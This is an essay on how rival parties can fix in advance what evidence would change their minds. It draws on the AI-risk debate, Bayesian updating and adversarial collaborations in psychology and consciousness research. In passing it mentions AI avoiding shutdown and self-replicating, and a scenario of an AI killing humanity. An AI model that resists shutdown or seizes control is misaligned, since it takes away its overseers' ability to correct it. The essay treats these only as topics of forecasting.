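# Precommitting to evidence thresholds in disputes over AI danger

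## What it means to fix the evidence in advance

Precommitting to evidence means writing down, before a result is in, what result would change one's mind, by how much, and who will judge whether it has appeared. In the debate over AI, some people think that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, while others put the chance far below one per cent. The first group is usually called "concerned" and the second "sceptical", though many sceptics still think the risk deserves attention. When something new happens, each camp tends to accuse the other of changing its standard of evidence after the fact. Precommitment, which is older than the AI debate, addresses this complaint.

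A public quarrel in the autumn of 2026 shows how the trouble arises. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had co-written "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, had voiced scepticism about such stories since 2018. In September Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined, and the two then exchanged open letters.

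*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's past statements about AI. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2019, in the days of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would not overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

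Pinker could point instead to "AI 2027", which had called 2027 its modal, or single most likely, year. When *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) appeared, that year was about six weeks away. Alexander put his own odds that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three, but gave no date.

Alexander and Pinker both have their facts right, but the facts hardly bear on each other. An AI's proof of a theorem does not show that AI will kill anyone, and a quiet 2026 does not refute a scenario that puts the killing in 2030, especially as the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later than their modal one. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, judges that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour the concerned, but also that the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of what is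 coming. On that reading, a sceptic can concede every item on Alexander's list and still think catastrophe unlikely. Alexander and Pinker have not agreed on how much a given advance, or a given quiet year, should change anyone's estimate of the danger. Pinker (2026) came close to asking for such an agreement when he turned down the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, suggesting that bets should be over verifiable predictions and not over which speaker an audience prefers.

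### The vocabulary

The ultimate question, or U, is the larger matter in dispute, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The parties can't wait for U to resolve, so they look for cruxes that will resolve sooner. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's belief about U. One crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI has developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown.

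A crux is a question, and a conditional forecast adds numbers to it by stating the probability a person gives to one event if another happens. A sceptic might say, "If METR reports this, I will put U at 1%, and if 2030 comes without such a report, at 0.05%." An evidence threshold is a result that a party describes before the result is known and says will change its belief or its conduct. Unlike a conditional forecast, it includes a promise. Forecasters can attach conditional probabilities to a hundred questions as an exercise without feeling bound by any of them, whereas someone who names a threshold has invited others to check whether they keep to it. A threshold need not concern belief. A company can commit to withholding a model that reaches a certain test score, whatever its staff think about extinction.

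Preregistration is a dated public record of predictions, methods and analysis that researchers make before they see the data. It stops them from choosing a favorable analysis afterwards, but a researcher can preregister a study without any opponent agreeing that the test is fair. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together to test their rival claims, usually with a neutral moderator. They can also preregister that study and still never say how far they would change their views if the result went against them. That commitment is the hardest to get, and neither procedure automatically produces it.

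Goalpost shifting is changing what would count as evidence after seeing the result, without a reason that people would have accepted beforehand. The condition about reasons is needed because it is sometimes legitimate to change the test after seeing the result.

### Why one failed prediction cannot refute a theory

In a classic argument from early in the twentieth century, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained that no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. A prediction also depends on assumptions about how the instruments work, about the surroundings, and about other theories that everyone takes for granted. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions, meaning background claims that a test relies on but does not check. When the prediction fails, the experimenter learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

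The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Duhem's example, an experiment by Léon Foucault on the nature of light. The theory of the day implied that light should travel faster in water than in air if it was a stream of particles, and slower if it was a wave. Foucault found that it travels slower in water, and many people took this to refute the particle theory. Duhem objected that the experiment had refuted only the whole system of assumptions behind the prediction, and that with enough effort physicists could have built a different particle optics to fit the result. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, holding that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by making large enough changes to their other beliefs. The problem is called the Duhem–Quine problem after the two of them.

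Scientists sometimes have good reason to do this, so it isn't just a debater's trick. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept Newton and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. On paper this looked like the same solution, but Vulcan didn't exist, and the anomaly lasted until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

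People on either side of the dispute can easily explain away unwelcome results from tests of AI systems. If a model fails a test of some dangerous skill, a concerned reader can suspect that the testers prompted it badly or that the model hid its ability. If it passes, a sceptic can suspect that the answers were in its training data or that the test environment was nothing like the real world. Any of these suspicions might be correct in a given case.

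Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, replied to Quine that what people can psychologically keep believing differs from what they can rationally defend, and that nobody has shown every rescue of a belief to be defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry finds this too quick, since the standards for a defensible rescue are themselves among the beliefs a person might revise. Still, Laudan's distinction is enough for two parties trying to settle a bet or a policy. They can agree with each other, before the result, on which auxiliary assumptions to accept as sound and what would count as a reason to reopen them, without needing a theory of rationality that binds everyone. A sceptic who has approved the test environment can still object to it later, but must then explain what has come to light since.

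### How far evidence should move a belief

Suppose the parties do agree on the test. How much should the result change their minds? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 25% is odds of 1 to 3. For a piece of evidence E,

P(U|E) / P(not U|E) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(E|U) / P(E|not U)]

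where P(U|E) means the probability of U given E. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if U is true than if it is false. New odds are old odds times the likelihood ratio.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics' median starting probability for U was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. If a sceptic and a concerned person with these starting probabilities both accept that some finding has a likelihood ratio of 10, the sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The concerned person's go from 1:3 to 10:3, about 77%. The other rows below show the results for stronger evidence.

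| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |

The gap triples after the first finding, although both people multiplied their odds by ten. An onlooker who saw only the percentages might conclude that the sceptic had barely listened. The sceptic needs a ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds, and the gap widens before it narrows along the way. Whether each person moved by the factor they had accepted is therefore a better test of whether they responded honestly to the evidence than whether the gap narrowed.

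Three findings with a ratio of 10 multiply to 1,000 only if they are independent, meaning that one makes the next more likely only by making U more likely. Three news stories about one incident count as one finding. The example also leaves out the most common problem, which is that the parties disagree about the ratio. Alexander's list of solved problems counts for a good deal if general intelligence leads to danger and very little if it does not. Humanity's survival to late 2026 has a ratio close to 1, because hardly anyone on either side expected otherwise. Writing the ratio down beforehand will not make the parties agree on it, but it will show their disagreement before there is a result to defend.

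### What people may expect of their own future beliefs

Bayes' rule also limits what a person can coherently expect to believe later. For any crux C,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. According to *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), this is because someone who has already assigned these probabilities gains no information by merely contemplating possible results, so doing so should not change their present belief.

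Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart", and who would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their current probability of doom must be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They expect, with 80% confidence, to become more worried. This is consistent, because the likely rise of 8 points balances an unlikely fall of 32. The entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on the forum LessWrong states the general principle that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

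The rule is strict for people with very low probabilities. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% names a result that would raise their probability to 1%. If P(C) is the chance they give to seeing that result, then 0.1% must equal P(C) × 1% plus the contribution from the case where the result doesn't appear. That contribution cannot be negative, so P(C) cannot exceed 10%. At exactly 10%, the sceptic would have to drop to zero if the result didn't appear. A more natural choice for P(C) is 5%, in which case they would drop to about 0.05%. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that one should never give more than a 1/x chance to one's probability later growing x-fold.

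Carlsmith applies this rule to people who say they will take the risk seriously once it has conventional academic backing, such as a paper in *Nature*, and who until then put it below one in a thousand. If they think such a paper is even 10% likely, and it would take them above 1%, their present estimate is too low. Carlsmith's own published estimates had a similar problem. They gave a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, which implied only about an 8% chance of disaster given such systems. Carlsmith realised that anyone facing those systems would be much more frightened than that. The rule also applies to people who are confident of doom, since someone 99.99% sure of it must give less than a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

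A broken limit is weak evidence against any single person. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and a sceptic whose estimate rises tenfold may be one of those cases. Counting many such sceptics adds little, since a thousand people reacting to the same model release are reacting to one event. As an exception, a person need not match the expected estimate of a future self they have reason to distrust. Carlsmith mentions a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once aboard the plane, but who should not adopt that estimate on the ground. Conditional forecasts are useful here because they prompt people to decide, while they still can, whether the alarm they expect to feel would be insight or nerves.

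When the two people from the table apply the rule to a single crux, they expect it to narrow their disagreement by different amounts. Suppose the worrying result has a 90% chance of appearing if U is true and a 9% chance if U is false, a likelihood ratio of 10. The sceptic then gives the result a 9% chance of appearing, and the concerned person gives it 29%. If it never appears, the concerned person's probability of U falls to about 3.5% and the gap nearly closes. The sceptic thinks this is very likely, and so expects the gap to shrink on average to about 10 percentage points, while the concerned person expects it to stay at almost 25. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar point more bluntly, saying that if one question could be expected to bring together people who are far apart, they would already disagree less.

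### The slowness of science and the speed of AI

Scientists get around differences in prior belief by gathering evidence until those differences no longer matter. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares this to a court of law. Judges exclude hearsay even when it is informative, and scientists likewise follow conservative norms about what counts as evidence. These norms produce a body of facts that people can agree on whatever they believed before, because the likelihood ratios are "giant". Cotra lists preregistration, reproducibility and peer review among the norms, and explains that outsiders can check whether someone followed a rule far more easily than whether someone is honest.

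Strong evidence can take a long time to arrive. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. Cotra reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years, and the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came ninety-four years after the estimate. A sceptic at 0.1% who waits for a ratio of 1,000 is in effect waiting for evidence that strong. Cotra, who is among the concerned, thinks that with AI such patience has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

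Cotra gives the example of a measurement that became outdated while people were still arguing about it. In 2025, a randomised trial by METR suggested that AI tools from early that year made open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal tasks without AI. The design relied on the auxiliary assumption that volunteers would accept random assignment, and within a year that assumption no longer held. Anyone who had named a repeat of the trial as their threshold would have been left without a verdict. The programmers' reluctance to give up AI would have been a strong hint that they found it useful, but it was not the evidence that person had agreed to accept.

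Some critics doubt that the numbers deserve this much attention. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the newsletter AI Snake Oil, accepts that exact probabilities make sense when there is a model behind them, as when Sherlock Holmes knows that a jewel is in one of six busts. Nobody has a comparable model of human extinction. Cotra disagrees with the newsletter about the danger but sympathises with its caution, and guesses that looser standards of evidence in policymaking would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI regulation. The objection applies to anyone who treats 0.1% as a measurement, but it is weaker against thresholds, which can be set with rough figures or none. Others can still hold a person to a claim like "this would make me at least ten times more worried" or "this would make us stop".

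Cotra is moderately hopeful that agreement will arrive in time, because AI's fast progress might speed up scientific consensus too. People used to argue over whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop, and all three have since happened. She may be right, but the Pinker–Alexander exchange took place after all three had happened. Facts about AI systems do not settle U unless people have said what they think those facts imply. A written threshold can record this without an eighty-year wait, but the parties must write it in a hurry, for instruments that may not last.

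### Four questions to put to every case

A precommitment can fail at several points. The threshold may be unclear, and a good check is whether a stranger, given only the written terms and the result, would reach the same verdict as the parties. The parties may also disagree about whether the result met the threshold, so it matters who decides and whether that person was chosen beforehand. Finally, a party may reject the verdict. Given Duhem's point, this is not necessarily bad faith, but an objection to the test deserves more weight if the party raised it before the data came in.

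Checking whether people changed their beliefs as they had said they would requires a record of what each person believed before and what each promised, and people keep such records far less often than they keep records of results. The answer is also easy to misread. A sceptic who promised to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, and does so, has kept the promise in full but will seem to a concerned opponent not to have moved at all.

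## Joint experiments by rival psychologists

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez seem to have been the first rivals in psychology to publish a jointly designed test of their claims, in 1988. They disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they have helped to set. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, while Latham's suggested that helping to set the goal makes little difference. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, recounts how the two worked with a mediator, Edwin Locke, to search each other's studies for differences in procedure that might explain their conflicting results.

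They found many differences between Erez's and Latham's experiments. Erez's participants discussed their goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's talked to one supervisor or experimenter. Half of Erez's participants had set their own goal before the experimenter introduced another. Erez worked in Israel and Latham in North America. Latham's experimenters thanked people and told them the goal was hard but attainable, while Erez's only named the score to reach.

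Latham and Erez then designed two experiments each, which research assistants ran. They had planned two in all, but had agreed to add two more if necessary. They concluded that assigning a goal in a supportive way, which they called "tell and sell", works as well as having people help to set it. Most of the other differences had little effect, or changed how committed people felt but not how they performed. Each author added a closing comment, and some disagreement remained, but much of the dispute turned out to concern an auxiliary assumption that "assigning a goal" meant the same thing in both laboratories.

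### Kahneman's protocol

Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize for work on judgment and decision-making, came to the idea independently. He and two colleagues published a method of this kind in 2001 and called it new. A few months later, they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001), reporting that Locke had told them the method, "though good, is not new".

Kahneman's interest went back to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls that he would get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the experiment produced that result, she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with the theory within minutes, as if, he says, she had gained 15 IQ points. When she finally designed a test of his view and the result went against him, he did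 the same.

His explanation is that people normally reason forwards, from a theory to what it predicts. To get from the theory to an unwelcome result, they need an extra assumption, which is hard to think of in advance, so they concede provisionally that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to find the assumption, which is much easier. They then sincerely believe that their only mistake was failing to see that the experiment proved nothing.

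The protocol that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* tries to contain this habit. It has eight steps:

1. Researchers tempted to attack a rival's paper consider proposing joint research instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, who coordinates the work, referees disagreements and collects the data.
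2. The two sides agree on a first study. Each looks for results that would change its mind "at least to some extent", and states how it would interpret results that went against it. The arbiter records these predictions.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. Both accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may propose one further experiment after seeing the result.
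5. Both commit beforehand to a joint article. If they still disagree at the end, they write separate discussions, and the arbiter holds them to a length fixed in advance.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Everyone works quickly and to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that requests for major revisions may be impossible to meet.

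The second step sets an evidence threshold, but a loose one, because "to some extent" doesn't commit anyone to a specific amount. The fourth step lets the loser try again, but only once and only to test their excuse for losing, so it weakens the threshold less than it seems to.

The dispute that produced the protocol concerned a fictional woman called Linda, who is bright and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to people judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype.

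Ralph Hertwig thought that the ambiguity of the word "and" caused much of the effect. When asked how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and feminists", people might count both groups together, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" covers people who are only one or the other. He proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the effect would vanish. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the effect would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. The table gives the average answers out of 100. Different participants judged each phrase, and a conjunction effect means that they gave a significantly higher number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers alone.

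| Experiment | Other categories shown | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 (Hertwig's proposal) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 (Kahneman's proposal) | Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. If the collaboration had ended there, he would have won on "and are", the one phrase the two had disagreed about. But Hertwig suspected that the extra category, high school teachers, was distorting the answers, and when the researchers dropped it, the effect disappeared for that phrase, as he had predicted. Kahneman then suggested adding five categories, and the effect came back. None of the three researchers had foreseen this pattern. Both sides had also expected a third wording, "who are", to remove the effect, but it did not in the first experiment.

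The threshold was clear, but the verdict depended on a detail that nobody had specified. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig thought it too early to say that ambiguity played no role. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people did not rely on the stereotype in some conditions. Kahneman also called his own account of the second experiment "admittedly post hoc" and named further results that would test it. For example, the error should return if participants were mildly distracted. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chandrashekar and colleagues. The study found the effect for Linda but not in a companion story about a man called James, and it found no support for the ambiguity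 explanation.

Mellers and colleagues presented the protocol as a set of suggestions that would have made their own experience better. Kahneman remembered the work as sometimes quite unpleasant, because he and Hertwig both wanted to win. They had argued about what they had predicted, so the protocol requires the arbiter to keep records. In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed, and he came to think this was likely and even desirable. Researchers tend to choose experiments that favour their own theory without noticing, whereas an opponent pushes for the ones most likely to count against it.

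### Income and happiness

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration of this kind concerned one of his own most quoted findings. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey, which asked people whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. Average emotional well-being rose with income and then levelled off. The famous figure of $75,000 a year for this plateau was the midpoint of an income bracket from $60,000 to $90,000.

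Matthew Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their smartphones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) drew on about 1.7 million of these reports and found that average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income went with the same gain for the poor as for the rich. The slope was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

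Killingsworth and Kahneman asked Mellers to mediate. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) starts from their agreement that both studies had tried to measure the same thing and that the smartphone method was better. Kahneman therefore accepted Killingsworth's straight line for the average. In return, Killingsworth accepted that the levelling off was a real pattern that any adequate study should reproduce, so it had to be somewhere in his own data.

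They jointly hypothesized that in an unhappy minority, unhappiness would diminish as income rose to a threshold and then stop diminishing, while in the happier majority, happiness would keep rising with income. They took the threshold from the 2010 study instead of looking for the best fit. That study's upper limit of $90,000 came to $97,000 after inflation, which fell in Killingsworth's bracket of $90,000 to $100,000, so they split the data at $100,000.

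They then used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of happiness at each income instead of to the average. The 15th percentile, for example, is the level of happiness that 15% of people at a given income fall below. The table shows how steeply some of the lower percentiles rose with log income.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
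| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

The slopes above $100,000 did not differ significantly from zero up to the 15th percentile, and the result at the 20th was marginal. From the 25th percentile up, happiness clearly kept rising with income. At the 85th percentile it rose faster above $100,000 than below, which nobody had predicted. All these effects are small. The correlation between income and average happiness was 0.09, and median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000.

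Both could accept the result because it explained each man's mistake without invalidating his data. In the Gallup survey, people with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on positive feelings, so the questions could hardly distinguish a contented person from a delighted one. The paper compares this with a dementia test that healthy people pass easily, which can't reveal differences among them. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, and their finding held for unhappy people. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the flattening among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest partly cancelled out.

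Kahneman revised a claim that had made headlines for a decade, but only by narrowing its scope. Deaton took no part, and according to a note in the paper, readers should not assume he endorses its conclusions.

Two outside critiques of the joint analysis appeared in 2024. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, calls the new account "conciliatory, but only thinly linked to the presented statistical evidence". The joint analysis fitted separate lines above and below $100,000 without requiring them to meet. As a result, happiness among the least happy 15% appeared to jump at that income, which the paper did not mention. When Arslan did not assume a shape in advance, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line, and any flattening seemed to begin only above $200,000, where there were few people. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions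 underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to the language about an "unhappy group" whose suffering is no longer relieved by more money. The people at the 15th percentile of happiness are not the same at different incomes, and the analysis did not adjust for anything else that might affect both income and happiness.

Fixing the threshold in advance kept the researchers from searching for the cut-off that gave the most appealing result, but it could not show that the cut-off was in the right place. The arbiter did not help with this either, because an arbiter guards against one side cheating the other, and here both sides had reason to welcome an answer that vindicated them both.

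### A threshold left open on purpose

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together three camps. One holds that conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals, another that neither side is more rigid overall, and a third that people at both political extremes are more rigid than moderates.

The team first had to agree on what rigidity is. Its members listed 44 measures from the literature and independently rated each for quality and political bias. They unanimously accepted only one, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. The team then tested pairs of political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs balanced between left and right. One such pair was the claims that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors.

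The final samples of the two preregistered studies included 6,181 people, who rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting it, and rated it again. A moderator who had neither helped to design the studies nor led published work for any of the camps analysed the data. Conservatives moved 17.7 points towards the evidence in the first study and 12.8 in the second, while liberals moved 20.4 and 14.7. In the combined data, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-described conservatism was associated with about one point less movement, and a similar increase in extremism with between 1.0 and 1.5 points less. When the researchers measured conservatism by people's feelings about particular issues, they found no significant relationship between conservatism and movement.

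The whole team accepted these numbers and signed a common conclusion that moderates were the least rigid and that, if any group stood out as rigid, it was the right, especially the far right. They agreed that the effects were too small to be of much practical use. The team expected scholars to differ over which theory this favours. Supporters of the rigidity-of-the-right theory could point out that conservatives moved less in both studies, on carefully balanced materials, and that no measure showed a significant difference in the other direction. Supporters of symmetry could reply that the difference was close to zero and vanished on several measures.

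The team considered any precise cut-off arbitrary, so it chose not to set a minimum difference that would count, and planned to decide together afterwards whether the results were meaningful. This was reasonable, because earlier estimates came from measures the team had just rejected as biased, and so gave no obvious benchmark. But without a minimum, it is hard to tell whether results support "conservatives are more rigid" or "there is no difference". Even an arbitrary cut-off, set beforehand, would have produced a verdict. The paper says that researchers, "including us", may need to update their beliefs. It measures how much thousands of participants updated theirs, but gives no such figure for its seven authors.

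### AI as an organiser of the dispute

A study from June 2026 did follow the researchers' own beliefs. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues took up a dispute that began in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. People who see a display of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to an ethnic minority. The two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate even more when that group is also a minority in their own community.

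The team used large language models to extract and organise each camp's claims and find where they really conflicted. The models also proposed experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered ones. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities, which made it possible to separate the effect of being rare in the display from the effect of being rare in daily life. Participants overestimated the size of the minority in the display, and did so more when that group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

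This is better evidence of changed minds than a joint conclusion, which co-authors can negotiate sentence by sentence. But it does not show that anyone moved as far as they had said they would, or that the AI helped. The study did not compare the procedure with an adversarial collaboration run without AI, or with any other way of settling disputes, and the camps might have converged just as much if a human arbiter had listed the claims. Mellers and colleagues offer the study as an illustration, and suggest that such a tool could make collaborations easier to start and seem fairer to both sides, because the models have no stake in the outcome.

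### Whether psychologists move as far as they predict

The most direct test of such promises is a 2021 study by McDiarmid, Smaldino and colleagues, which was not itself an adversarial collaboration. It measured research psychologists' beliefs before and after four large replication projects, in which teams repeated earlier experiments to see whether the reported effects were real. The psychologists said how strongly they believed in the effects, predicted how much the new results would change their minds, and reported their beliefs again after seeing the results. According to UC Merced's *Prof. Paul Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), their predictions were accurate, and they updated their beliefs just as readily when the results differed from what they had expected.

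The psychologists also did not become more critical of a replication when criticism would have protected their existing beliefs. Personal investment in an effect did not noticeably hold them back, and those who scored higher on intellectual humility changed their beliefs only slightly more. However, they updated less than they should have under a Bayesian model if they trusted the results. A psychologist who suspects that a replication was flawed is right to update less. But the shortfall also shows the limits of keeping one's word, because these psychologists changed their beliefs as much as they had promised and may have promised too little.

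All this is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's claim in his lecture that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". He expected opponents to go back on their commitments in good faith, and predicted the same for the large collaborations on theories of consciousness, whose participants had agreed to take unwelcome results seriously.

One of Kahneman's own examples suggests how he and the replication study could both be right. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he had relied on studies of behavioural priming, such as one in which people made to think of old age walked more slowly. When replications discredited much of this work, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not name an important opinion he had changed as a result. The replication study measured psychologists' beliefs about particular effects, for which one large experiment can be nearly decisive, while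 Kahneman was mostly talking about the larger views that such effects are supposed to support.

In the terms used for AI risk, a person can update fully on a crux and hardly at all on U. That is legitimate if they said beforehand that the crux would matter little to them. The psychologists in the replication study made predictions about updates on the equivalent of a crux. Kahneman's failure was in updating on the equivalent of U, and he had promised nothing about that.

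Kahneman still thought the method worthwhile, partly because it spared people the sarcasm of ordinary academic controversy and partly because others were watching. He says that the priming researchers never conceded, but that everyone now knows a graduate student would be unwise to stake a career on priming. A field can correct itself this way even if its leading figures never change their minds, as long as it has time to wait for the next generation of students.

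## Rival theories of consciousness tested together

Kahneman expected researchers on consciousness to go back on their commitments in good faith, as he and Treisman had. This can now be checked, because the results of their best-known joint experiment appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. The Cogitate Consortium tested global neuronal workspace theory, represented by Stanislas Dehaene, against integrated information theory (IIT), represented by Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly. According to a press release from the Bernstein Network, everyone involved agreed beforehand to accept any outcome.

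### Two accounts of seeing a picture

According to workspace theory, specialised circuits do much of the brain's work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it sets off ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity that broadcasts it across a network joining the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to parietal and high-level sensory areas. Each ignition updates the brain's model of the world, so the brain needs one only when something changes. When someone looks at a photograph, there should be a burst when it appears, near silence while it stays the same, and another burst when it vanishes.

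IIT's proponents start with properties that they think every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. They answer that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within the system. The amount of consciousness depends on how far that structure resists being broken down into separate parts, a quantity they call phi. They conjecture that phi is highest in a "hot zone" at the back of the brain, where neurons form dense, grid-like networks.

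If IIT is right, the activity behind an experience must last as long as the experience does. The areas that register a face as a face should also stay synchronized with those that register its edges and position. The theories' predictions therefore differ on where and when this activity should occur in the brain while a picture is on a screen.

### What the theorists agreed to

Planning began in Seattle in March 2018. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, led the project and worked out the predictions with the theorists. The plan was published as Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and Boly were co-authors. It sorted possible results into those that would support a theory, those that would count against it, and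 negative results that would be less conclusive because the methods might be at fault. These conditions applied only to the theories, so the theorists did not have to say how much confidence they would lose if a prediction failed.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed up for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. In each block, participants looked out for two targets. When these were a face and an object, for example, letters were plainly visible but irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate brain activity due to seeing from activity due to doing the task.

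The consortium used three recording methods because each has a different weakness. It scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity well but is slow. It recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is fast but locates activity less precisely. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Electrodes are fast and precise, but they record only near where surgeons placed them.

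Researchers without a stake in either theory were to collect and analyse the data. For fMRI and MEG, they tuned their methods on a third of the data and kept the rest for the final test. But the theorists were not completely separate from this work. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the project's page about the paper, lists Boly as a methodological adviser and as a principal investigator at Wisconsin, one of the three electrode sites.

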